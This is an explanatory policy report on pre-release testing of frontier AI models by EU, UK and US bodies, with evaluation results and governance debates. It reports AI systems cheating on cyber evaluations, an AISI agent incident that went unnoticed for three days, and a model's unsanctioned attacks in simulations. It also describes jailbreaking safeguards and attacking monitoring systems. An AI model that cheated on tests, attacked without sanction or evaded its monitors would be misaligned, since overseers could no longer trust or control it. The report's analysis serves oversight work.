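Testers would also have been little help with most of the questions the Office has asked so far. Testing a model cannot show how many incidents a company has had or how well it protects the weights from theft. The Office has to learn this from internal records, staff and whistleblowers, which is a reason to favour embedded evaluators or inspections over a bigger laboratory.

The Office can check companies' results by rerunning a random sample. If 10% of the results in a Model Report are wrong and the Office properly repeats 20 chosen at random, the chance that it finds at least one error is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If 5% are wrong, the chance is about 64%. The computing would also be affordable, judging by the earlier estimate for 300 attempts at one task. A company that knew the Office could do this would have good reason to check its own figures carefully.

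Spot checks are seriously limited because they cover only the tests the company chose to run. They would not have revealed how Mythos 5 behaves in an impossible hacking task if nobody had thought to set one. Finding such gaps takes people who can design new tests, and they need access to the model early enough for their results to affect the release.

Testers would not settle disagreements about what counts as a good result either. Martino Lena argues that extra experts would still be grading against standards that providers set. Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the judgements providers have to make, such as how to score refusals, and require them to explain each choice. This would cost little compared with a laboratory, and it would make spot checks and external evaluators' reports easier to compare.

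The Office can therefore leave most routine testing to others, as long as it has a small team that can repeat selected tests and invent new ones. Another reason to build that team is that the Commission needs an Article 92 evaluation before it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk. Outsiders may carry out the evaluation, but the Commission's own staff would have to defend the findings against a company whose engineers know the model far better.

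## What are the EU's planned evaluation capacity and secure testing platform for?

The Commission plans to fund a new body, an "EU evaluation capacity", to supply some of the testers that the AI Office lacks. This body would test advanced models for systemic risks before release and check whether the providers' safeguards work. The Commission expects it to start in 2027. A separate secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, would let hospitals, banks, energy companies and public authorities try out AI for cyber defence on simulated networks. Both projects come from the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 7 July. Neither appeared to be running in early December.

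The European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026) lists the evaluation capacity and the secure testing platform as separate items. According to a footnote in the plan, the two kinds of testing need different skills and resources. Some news reports treated them as one project, which is easy to do because both involve testing AI models, both cover cybersecurity, and they appear a page apart in the plan.

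| | Evaluation capacity | Secure testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Due | 2027 | End of 2026 |
| Who sets it up | Whoever wins a Commission call | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service |
| Purpose | To assess how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work | To find out whether an AI tool does a particular defensive job well |
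| Main users of the results | Providers and, through them, the AI Office | Organisations that may adopt the tool |
| Role under the AI Act | Supports compliance through its evaluations | Not for checking compliance |

### One model, two tests

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at hacking. Testers at the evaluation capacity might put a version without safeguards in a simulated company network and see how much of an attack it can complete alone. They would then try to get past the refusals and filters on the version that customers will get. If the model completes the attack and the safeguards fail within a day, the testers would report a serious risk.

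A hospital considering buying the same model could instead test how well it responds to ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. On the platform, the hospital's security team could connect the model to a simulated hospital network, with invented patient records, laboratory computers and bedside monitors, and stage an attack. The team would measure how quickly the model detected the attack, how many false alarms it raised, and whether it could cut off an infected computer without also disconnecting intensive care.

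An ability that adds to the risk the evaluation capacity would report can also make a model more useful to an organisation trying it on the platform. A hospital, for example, wants a tool that checks its own systems to be good at finding software flaws. A good result on the platform also doesn't show whether a criminal could misuse the model. A bank that had tried a model there could not vouch for the model's safety, and the provider could not use the bank's trial in place of an evaluation for systemic risk.

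### What the evaluation capacity would do

According to the plan, most of the leading organisations that test models for others before release are outside the EU. The Commission wants some of that expertise and the related equipment inside the EU. It describes the capacity as "a European choice" for third-party evaluation and hopes it will help a wider group of European evaluators to develop.

The capacity would be the kind of external evaluator that the Code of Practice requires. Its work "must include" cybersecurity, where the Commission thinks Europe already has top specialists. The plan also mentions biotechnology and "other areas", but does not commit the capacity to covering them. The code lists four main risks, so if the capacity covered only cybersecurity, a provider would still need other evaluators for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

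The plan mentions testing models' capabilities and safeguards, but not their conduct. The Commission published it three weeks before AISI discovered its July incident, which strengthened the case for testing conduct. The call for applicants could still include such tests.

The evaluation capacity could report that a model failed to complete an attack, or that its filters withstood two weeks of attempts to break them. It will not be a conformity assessment body, so it could not certify that the model complies with the AI Act. A provider that advertised a good report as official approval would be misdescribing it.

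### How a finding would reach the AI Office

The capacity's reports would normally go to the AI Office through the company whose model it had tested. Combining the plan with the code's rules gives the following route:

1. The provider chooses the capacity as an external evaluator and gives it a version of the model.
2. The capacity runs its tests and reports to the provider.
3. The provider takes the findings into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and may strengthen the safeguards.
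4. The provider includes the capacity's report in its Model Report.
5. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the day of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later.

The provider controls every step before the last. If the capacity's testers report on a Friday that a jailbreak defeats the model's safeguards, the provider could add a filter over the weekend and release the model on Monday. The Office may then have the jailbreak report and the company's assurance that the filter works, but no outside test of it. AISI was in much the same position with GPT-5.5 in April, when it could not properly test OpenAI's final fix.

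Confidentiality agreements could also limit what the provider passes on. The Commission could avoid this by requiring the capacity, as a condition of funding, to send its reports to the Office and the provider at the same time. Under the plan, the capacity will give "early warning signals" when it identifies risks. This may imply some direct contact with the Office, but the plan doesn't specify who would receive the warnings or how soon. Direct reporting would be valuable because the Office might otherwise learn of problems only after the model's release.

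A test that a provider arranges for its own Model Report is not an Article 92 evaluation, so even an alarming report from that test would not by itself allow the Commission to order the provider to reduce a systemic risk. But the Office could treat the report as a reason to demand documents and then open a formal evaluation.

The Commission might want to appoint the capacity for that evaluation too, because its staff would already know the model. But if the capacity had attracted the main providers, it would have had recent contracts with all of them. The Commission would have to take these contracts into account, and a company facing an order or a fine would raise them.

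### What the platform would offer

Organisations would bring their own tools and access keys (the codes that identify a customer to a model's provider) to the platform, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their test methods. ENISA, working with the Joint Research Centre, would decide who gets access and combine the results. The organisers would supply the simulated networks and the common security and confidentiality rules.

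Some of these networks already exist. The plan prioritises adapting existing cyber ranges and would build new ones only for sectors that have none. The Joint Research Centre also runs a platform that it could upgrade. Companies could offer their own ranges and might receive combined results from relevant tests in return. An electricity company, for example, could contribute a simulated control room and learn how well various AI tools protected it, without finding out which competitor had tested which tool.

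For most participants, the price of using a model would probably be a small part of the cost. A hospital that tried 20 attack scenarios ten times each would need 200 runs. At the earlier estimate of $8.10 for a run of 5 million tokens, the model would cost about $1,600. Runs ten times as long would cost about $16,000. The hospital would also need people to set up the scenarios, connect the tools and judge the results, and a small hospital may not have them. The plan offers guidance from ENISA and training for security staff, but no money for taking part in the tests.

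The freedom to choose tools and methods suits organisations with different systems, but it makes the results hard to combine. One bank might count an attack as detected if the AI raises an alarm within an hour, while another might allow only five minutes. The banks might also give the model harnesses of very different quality. An average of their scores would mean very little. To address this, ENISA could ask every participant to run a few standard scenarios in addition to its own.

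Participants would also run capable agents in an environment that holds attack tools, and a hosted model needs at least one connection to its provider's computers. AISI has far more experience than most hospitals, yet it did not notice for three days what its agents were doing. The platform's shared rules therefore need to specify who watches the agents and who can stop them, rather than leaving this to each participant as part of its "testing methods".

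### The Blueprint, and access to restricted models

Some organisations may have no access key to bring, because some providers offer their best hacking models only to selected customers. The Commission complains that the selection criteria are often unclear and that the decisions are often made outside Europe. It is therefore preparing a "European Blueprint for structured access" with ENISA, also due by the end of 2026. The Blueprint would suggest which kinds of European organisation should get restricted models for cyber defence, what security they need, and how providers could handle their requests.

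The Blueprint would be guidance and place no new obligations on providers. It should also cover what the EU would do if a company or a foreign government cut off access. For models needed more generally, the Commission will look into buying access jointly with member states. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations and pointed to Brussels' reliance on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. That is a fair description of the Blueprint, which would not require American providers to change anything.

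Open-weight models partly solve the problem, because participants could run them without anyone's permission. The plan aims to open some of the EU's publicly supported AI computing centres for testing models in cyber defence, but it gives no date. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That lag matters less for a hospital that needs competent help with its security alerts than for an evaluator looking for new dangers.

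The Blueprint would do little to help the evaluation capacity. It concerns organisations that want to use a model to defend themselves, often one the provider already offers to selected customers. Evaluators need unreleased versions, preferably with the safeguards removed, which the Blueprint is not meant to provide.

### Where the projects stood in early December

The European Commission does not appear to have opened the call for the evaluation capacity. Its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page last updated on 24 November, still refers to the capacity, the Blueprint and the platform in the future tense. This is weak evidence, because the wording may date from July.

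No budget for the capacity has appeared either, although the plan gives figures for other work, including €200 million for research and development on AI and cybersecurity. The money could come from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for putting digital technology into use. The European Commission amended its plans for the programme on 4 December to add work on cybersecurity and trustworthy AI. Its announcement, *Digital Europe Programme amended to support the deployment of innovative digital capacities*, does not mention the evaluation capacity, but it describes the additions only in broad terms.

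The timetable is tight. If the call opened in January 2027 for three months, and the Commission took another six to choose a winner and sign an agreement, work would begin in October. The winner would have to hire specialists, write private test tasks, and build and check its containment before any provider should trust it with an unreleased model. A new organisation could hardly do all that by the end of the year. An existing evaluator could start testing much sooner, which may influence the Commission's choice.

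The plan has no rules on who may apply. It says the capacity should build on expertise in the member states, and Commissioner Virkkunen has been cautious about bodies from outside the EU. Excluding them would serve the aim of keeping expertise in Europe, but it would also rule out most organisations with experience of this work. One compromise would be a European-led consortium with foreign partners, who could train European staff. The Commission would have to decide whether those partners could handle confidential findings.

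The platform is further along. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 9 October that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) were building it and that it was still due by the end of the year. No launch had been reported by early December. A modest first version, perhaps the JRC's existing platform with one or two sectors connected, could meet the deadline.

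Separately from both projects, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are testing models themselves. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that ENISA has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and is trying a couple of Chinese open-weight ones. The Joint Research Centre is running Chinese models on its own secure computers as part of a wider study of the capabilities, limitations and risks of leading models. An official told Politico that safety and security were not the study's main focus. The work should give both organisations useful practice, but it is not testing before release.

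### Who would pay for the evaluations?

The Commission says it will "support the establishment" of the capacity, which suggests public money at the start but leaves open who will pay the running costs. By the earlier estimate, the computing needed to test one model thoroughly on 71 hacking tasks would cost about $1.7 million, so testing ten models a year would cost about $17 million. Providers might pay much of this, because the code requires them to make sure that testers have enough computing power. It would be harder for providers to pay the testers' salaries without affecting the testers' independence.

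If providers paid fees, the capacity would depend on a handful of companies, since few develop frontier models. It could lose staff if it lost one customer. The code requires external evaluators to be financially independent of the provider, so the capacity would need either many customers or enough public money to survive without any particular one. Permanent EU funding for salaries, with providers supplying only computing and access, seems safer, although taxpayers would then pay for part of the testing that companies need in order to sell their products.

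### Would providers have to use it, and how early?

The plan does not require providers to use the capacity, and a company that already works with METR or AISI may see little reason to add another evaluator.

The capacity could still put some pressure on companies that never use it. Once a publicly funded European evaluator exists, a signatory to the code will find it harder to skip outside testing on the grounds that no qualified evaluator was available. That pressure depends on the capacity covering the risk in question and having staff available when needed. It does not affect the code's other exception, for models that are similarly safe to an existing one.

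The plan is to evaluate models "before release", but it gives the capacity no right to see them by any particular date. Even the 20 business days in the code could be too short. For a model due out on Monday 1 March 2027, that period would begin on 1 February. If the testers spent a week adapting their tasks, two weeks running them and a week analysing the results, they would finish on Friday 26 February, leaving the provider a weekend to fix any problems they found. It would help to start with an earlier version and do a final check of the finished model, but the capacity would have to negotiate for both.

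The AI Office may know about a model months ahead from the provider's notification, and in principle it could tell the evaluation capacity's staff to prepare. But these notifications will often contain commercial secrets, and the plan has no arrangement for sharing them. A simpler option would be for providers to agree to a testing schedule as a condition of using a free public service.

### Can it help both the companies and their regulator?

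According to the plan, the capacity will both help providers comply with the AI Act and support the Commission as regulator. These aims are partly compatible. A competent test lets a provider fix a weak safeguard and gives the Office better evidence than the provider's own figures. A financial audit is similar in that the company pays for it, and investors and regulators rely on it.

Providers can choose their evaluator, so if the EU's capacity is strict, they may take their next model to a more lenient one. This would hurt the capacity even if the EU paid all its salaries, because it needs models to test. If providers saw it as an arm of the AI Office, they might also give it less access than they give a private firm, or involve it only with models they expected to do well.

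Auditors and conformity assessment bodies work under detailed legal rules on independence, but those rules will not automatically cover the planned evaluation capacity. The European Commission's current criteria for external evaluators, which the AI Office is turning into a scoring system, are mainly about independence from the provider. The Office would also be scoring a body that the Commission had paid to create, and competing private evaluators would have reason to object if the capacity scored well. The Office could ask its Scientific Panel to do the scoring instead.

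A footnote sensibly limits "support" for compliance to the evaluations themselves. If the capacity also advised a provider on how to design its filters, it would later be testing its own advice and would have a reason to find that the filters worked. The call could rule this out by forbidding paid advice to providers. It could also require the capacity to publish a summary of each evaluation, including any access it requested but did not get, so that outsiders could see whether it was being lenient to keep its customers.

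## How does the UK AI Security Institute test models before release?

AISI tests the models that companies choose to share with it. It began testing before release in the winter of 2023–24 and has since built up the staff, private tasks and cyber ranges that the EU still lacks. But no British law guarantees it a model to test. For 17 days in the autumn of 2026, the two leading American companies were also under a White House request to hold back their new models.

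### Money, staff and computing

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), gave a newer figure of £80 million a year in a speech in Doha on 5 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared this with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, which is 25,000 times as much. The £80 million may reflect a budget increase, or it may include money that the lower figure leaves out, such as the £15 million or more that AISI can raise for research grants.

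The technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, so it has at least tripled in two years. The British government calls it the largest testing team of any state-backed AI body. Some of the team don't test new models and instead study how AI influences people, how to monitor agents and how society can adapt. AISI's leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector.

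AISI also has priority access to Britain's public AI computers, part of a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. This access helps it test open-weight models and run its own experiments. It helps much less with hosted models, for which AISI depends on the usage the provider allows or AISI can afford to buy. By the earlier estimate, thoroughly testing one model on 71 hacking tasks would cost about $1.7 million, or roughly 2% of a £66 million budget.

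### What the agreements cover

AISI has voluntary arrangements with at least four large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have shared models before release since 2024 and have let AISI's specialists attack their safeguards. Google DeepMind expanded an existing collaboration in December 2025 through a memorandum of understanding on research. Microsoft reached an agreement with AISI in May 2026 to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards, and research how society can withstand harm from AI.

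The AI Security Institute describes these arrangements only briefly on its blog and mentions no minimum testing period or right to see every new model. Memoranda of this kind are usually not legally binding, and the time for testing has varied a good deal.

### When a company declines

If a company declines pre-release testing, AISI can't fine it or delay the model's launch. AISI can still test the model after release, as any customer could, but it then normally has to work with the safeguards on.

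Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI could not test before release. It launched on 1 September 2026 for approved American organisations only. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before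 Politico's report.

A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. However, ITPro reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Either the American review of Astra finished early enough for AISI to test the model before release, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

The White House then reversed course and let American developers give AISI early access again, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government, but did not name the models. If they included the three released on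 22 September, customers had already been using those for nearly three weeks.

### Has Britain proposed a legal duty?

Britain has no law that requires companies to let anyone test a frontier model, and in early December the government opposed passing one. This is a retreat from Labour's position before it took office. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that year, had also promised a statutory code requiring AI companies to share testing data.

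The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address AI risks, including through the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Such reports could help AISI decide what to investigate, but they would not give it access to models for testing.

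The Labour MP Alex Sobel has put forward a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors. Such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

Pressure for a testing law has grown since then. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the ten gaps it identified, and suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. In the Doha speech, Metreweli called for independent testing before commercial release, including for open-weight models, and compared it to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. On BBC television the next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law, arguing that Britain could lose access to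 technology it needs if it acted alone.

### One test from start to finish: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within two weeks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI calls the work pre-deployment testing, but its account doesn't state when access began or how long the testers had, so readers can't judge how much a longer test might have added.

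The testers began with capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty and then moved to two cyber ranges. They told the model to attack and gave it the network access to do so.

| Test | Attempts | Token limit per attempt | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, two easier levels | 5 per task | 2.5 million | Shown on a chart with earlier models |
| Capture-the-flag, two harder levels | 5 per task | 50 million | 73% success at expert level |
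| The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million | Completed 3 times; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| Cooling Tower | Not stated | 100 million | Not completed |

No model could do any of the expert tasks before April 2025, so a 73% success rate was a large change in a year. In The Last Ones, the model starts by exploring a simulated company network and must take full control of it to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole test. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

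Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes the model's progress in the seven failed attempts.

Cooling Tower represents an organisation with industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached that equipment, so, as AISI noted, the failure provides little evidence about whether the model could attack a power station or a water plant.

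AISI also expected the model to score higher with more than 100 million tokens, but its July study of computing budgets later found that the model's scores on The Last Ones had levelled off by 100 million.

AISI judged that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access. The test ranges had no defenders and few of the security tools a real company would have, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

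The published account includes the scores, comparisons with other models, token limits and these caveats, along with basic security advice for organisations. It covers only hacking ability. AISI kept the tasks private, so outsiders can assess the method but can't repeat the test.

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. AISI's results were consistent with that decision, but Anthropic had its own tests and may have decided the same without AISI's results.

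AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The difference between the two versions on The Last Ones could be chance, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The newer version did so within weeks of the first report, under the same model name.

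### GPT-5.5 and later models

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports both models' results and describes six shorter-format hacking tasks that would each take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

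The two models were therefore close in ability, but Anthropic restricted one and OpenAI put the other on general sale. Sceptics have used this to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but weaker evidence of a gain in finding them. The release decisions also depended on the models' safeguards.

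AISI has published less about the hacking ability of the newest closed models. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity, its top level, but AISI's report on Astra covers the model's conduct, specifically the unsanctioned attacks in simulations described earlier. AISI published that report on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revised on 9 September, had warned that observing no failures in the company's tests did not show that the model was reliable in every setting.

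The newest model in AISI's published tests is probably Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared in October's replays of the July incident. As of 25 November, the institute's blog listed no evaluation of the models Anthropic released that month.

AISI also tests open-weight models, usually after release. In July it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Testing a new closed model therefore also gives a government some warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. If the July gap held, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

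### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Because AISI had given successive models comparable tasks, it could measure change across the field over time, which a company testing only its own products can't do.

Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier. Some of these figures were soon out of date. The report's highlights included the first expert-level hacking task completed by any model, and four months later Mythos Preview was solving 73% of such tasks.

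The report also measured safeguards by how long AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak. This time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, an increase of about 40 times. The specialists still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model is a good measure of its safeguards only while attackers need experts. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can find jailbreaks, the computing time it needs may be a more useful measure.

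According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI also shares its findings with security agencies, and with companies so that they can strengthen their safeguards. The government says the report neither predicts the future nor assesses real-world risk from AI, because all the results come from controlled tests.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can reliably complete, called the time horizon, was doubling about every eight months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

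If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in *t* months. In a year, it becomes 2.8 times as long if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Within eight months, Mythos Preview was solving all the tasks that take eight hours or more. Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or 4.9 doublings, which would have taken about 23 months at the faster of the two rates. This comparison may exaggerate the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily the best model at hacking when it was released, but AISI also found that both new models were well above the trend. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions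 or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

- Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them.
- AISI timed experts on just over a third of all the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
- Few models were at the frontier in this period. Leaving out any one of them before Mythos Preview moves the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is a fairly small change.
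- The tasks test separate skills in self-contained setups, so the trend may not hold for attacks on real, defended networks.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. This limit understates what the models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. AISI is building harder ranges with active defenders because the existing tasks can no longer distinguish between the best models.

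AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 on METR's software tasks, which gives the trend some support. Because these are different tasks from another organisation, a quirk in AISI's own set is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The direction of the trend is well supported, but the exact rate is a poor basis for predicting when models will reach a particular level of danger.

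### Does the institute depend too much on goodwill?

Critics argue that an institute without legal powers sees only what companies, or their governments, allow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can no longer count on its privileged access. September's events, the short testing periods and the untested fix to GPT-5.5 support their view.

Dependence could also make AISI reluctant to publish bad news about companies whose next models it wants to see. There is some evidence against this. AISI named Mythos 5 as the model involved in its July incident and reported attempts to cheat in all its cyber evaluations. It published its unfavourable findings about Astra during the 17 days when its access was in doubt. Outsiders can't know whether it has withheld other findings.

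Defenders of the voluntary system argue that goodwill brings earlier and deeper access than a legal order would. AISI describes its access to companies' development methods as "privileged" and says this lets it support their decisions about safety. It has an interest in saying so, but some examples support the claim. In 2026 it tested the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally by attacking them. These systems are not products, and a law about releasing models might not cover them. Anthropic also gave AISI a second version of Mythos Preview, and developers have switched off their cyber filters for its tests.

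These examples are stronger evidence that the UK AI Security Institute tests models in depth than that it gets access early. It had three working days with Opus 4.6, which was not early access by any reasonable standard. The results can't yet be compared with those of compulsory testing, because the EU has no reported evaluation under its new powers.

A British law would also have had mixed effects in September. If it applied to models on sale in Britain, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It could have covered Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models. That would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse the White House's request, or a commercial reason to launch later in Britain. Reynolds fears later launches. The risk is real because, as the MPs' committee acknowledges, most leading developers are in the United States and China,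 beyond British jurisdiction.

A narrower law could keep the voluntary system and let the government demand access for AISI only when a company refuses it. Little would change for companies that already cooperate. But the law could not override an American export ban like the one that temporarily cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access instead. The institute could set requirements for private British testing firms, which the national accreditation service would certify, and do more research on how to verify developers' claims. The government is pursuing an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact, through its 2027 G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has kept open the option of introducing British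 rules before the talks finish.

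## How does the US centre test models before release?

Like its British counterpart, the American centre, CAISSI, tests models that companies agree to share. It has agreements with five large developers but publishes very little about the American models it sees before release. Since June 2026 it has also had to work alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency for communications and computer networks. The NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to warrant early government access, which companies also give voluntarily.

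### What the agreements provide

The centre made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. They gave it access to "major new models" before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover all frontier companies.

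In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements were continuing under updated memoranda.

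The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret knowledge of real attackers. Officials from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The taskforce presumably gives the centre, a small organisation, access to weapons specialists it could not hire itself.

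When NIST, the centre's parent agency, announced the agreements, it did not mention a minimum testing period or a right to see every new model. The testing window can be as short as one week, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

In the same announcement, NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. The count appears to include models already on the market as well as unreleased ones, and NIST gives no breakdown by type or company. One model can also go through several evaluations, so the number isn't comparable with the 30 or more systems that AISI had tested by December 2025.

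The centre's mandate is wider than testing. NIST also expects it to look for backdoors in foreign models and to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Defending companies in this way could make it harder for the centre to work with the EU's AI Office. The centre has also agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. Its findings may therefore have some practical effect, since an agency can decline to buy a model that performs badly.

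### One published evaluation: GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the centre tests models, although it tested this Chinese open-weight model after release. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June. The centre finished its work on 8 July and released the findings on 17 July.

The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers. They used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that compression or a wrong setting was not lowering the scores. They used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it.

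The hardest hacking test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 possible steps it achieves across all the flaws, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code.

The table gives some of the results as percentages:

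| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

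The models score almost the same on the science questions but far apart on ExploitBench and PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks are private.

To combine tests of different difficulty, the centre scores all the models on one scale, where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

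On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which is consistent with AISI's finding of a lag of four to seven months. In the spring, the centre had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier.

In the safeguards tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they set it to work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These tests cover only misuse through prompts, not copies of the model altered to remove its refusals.

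The capability tests ran with the American companies' filters off, but every model kept its refusal training, so the scores may understate what some models could do. The report is still a rare public source of the centre's measurements of American models, including Mythos Preview.

### What Executive Order 14409 changes

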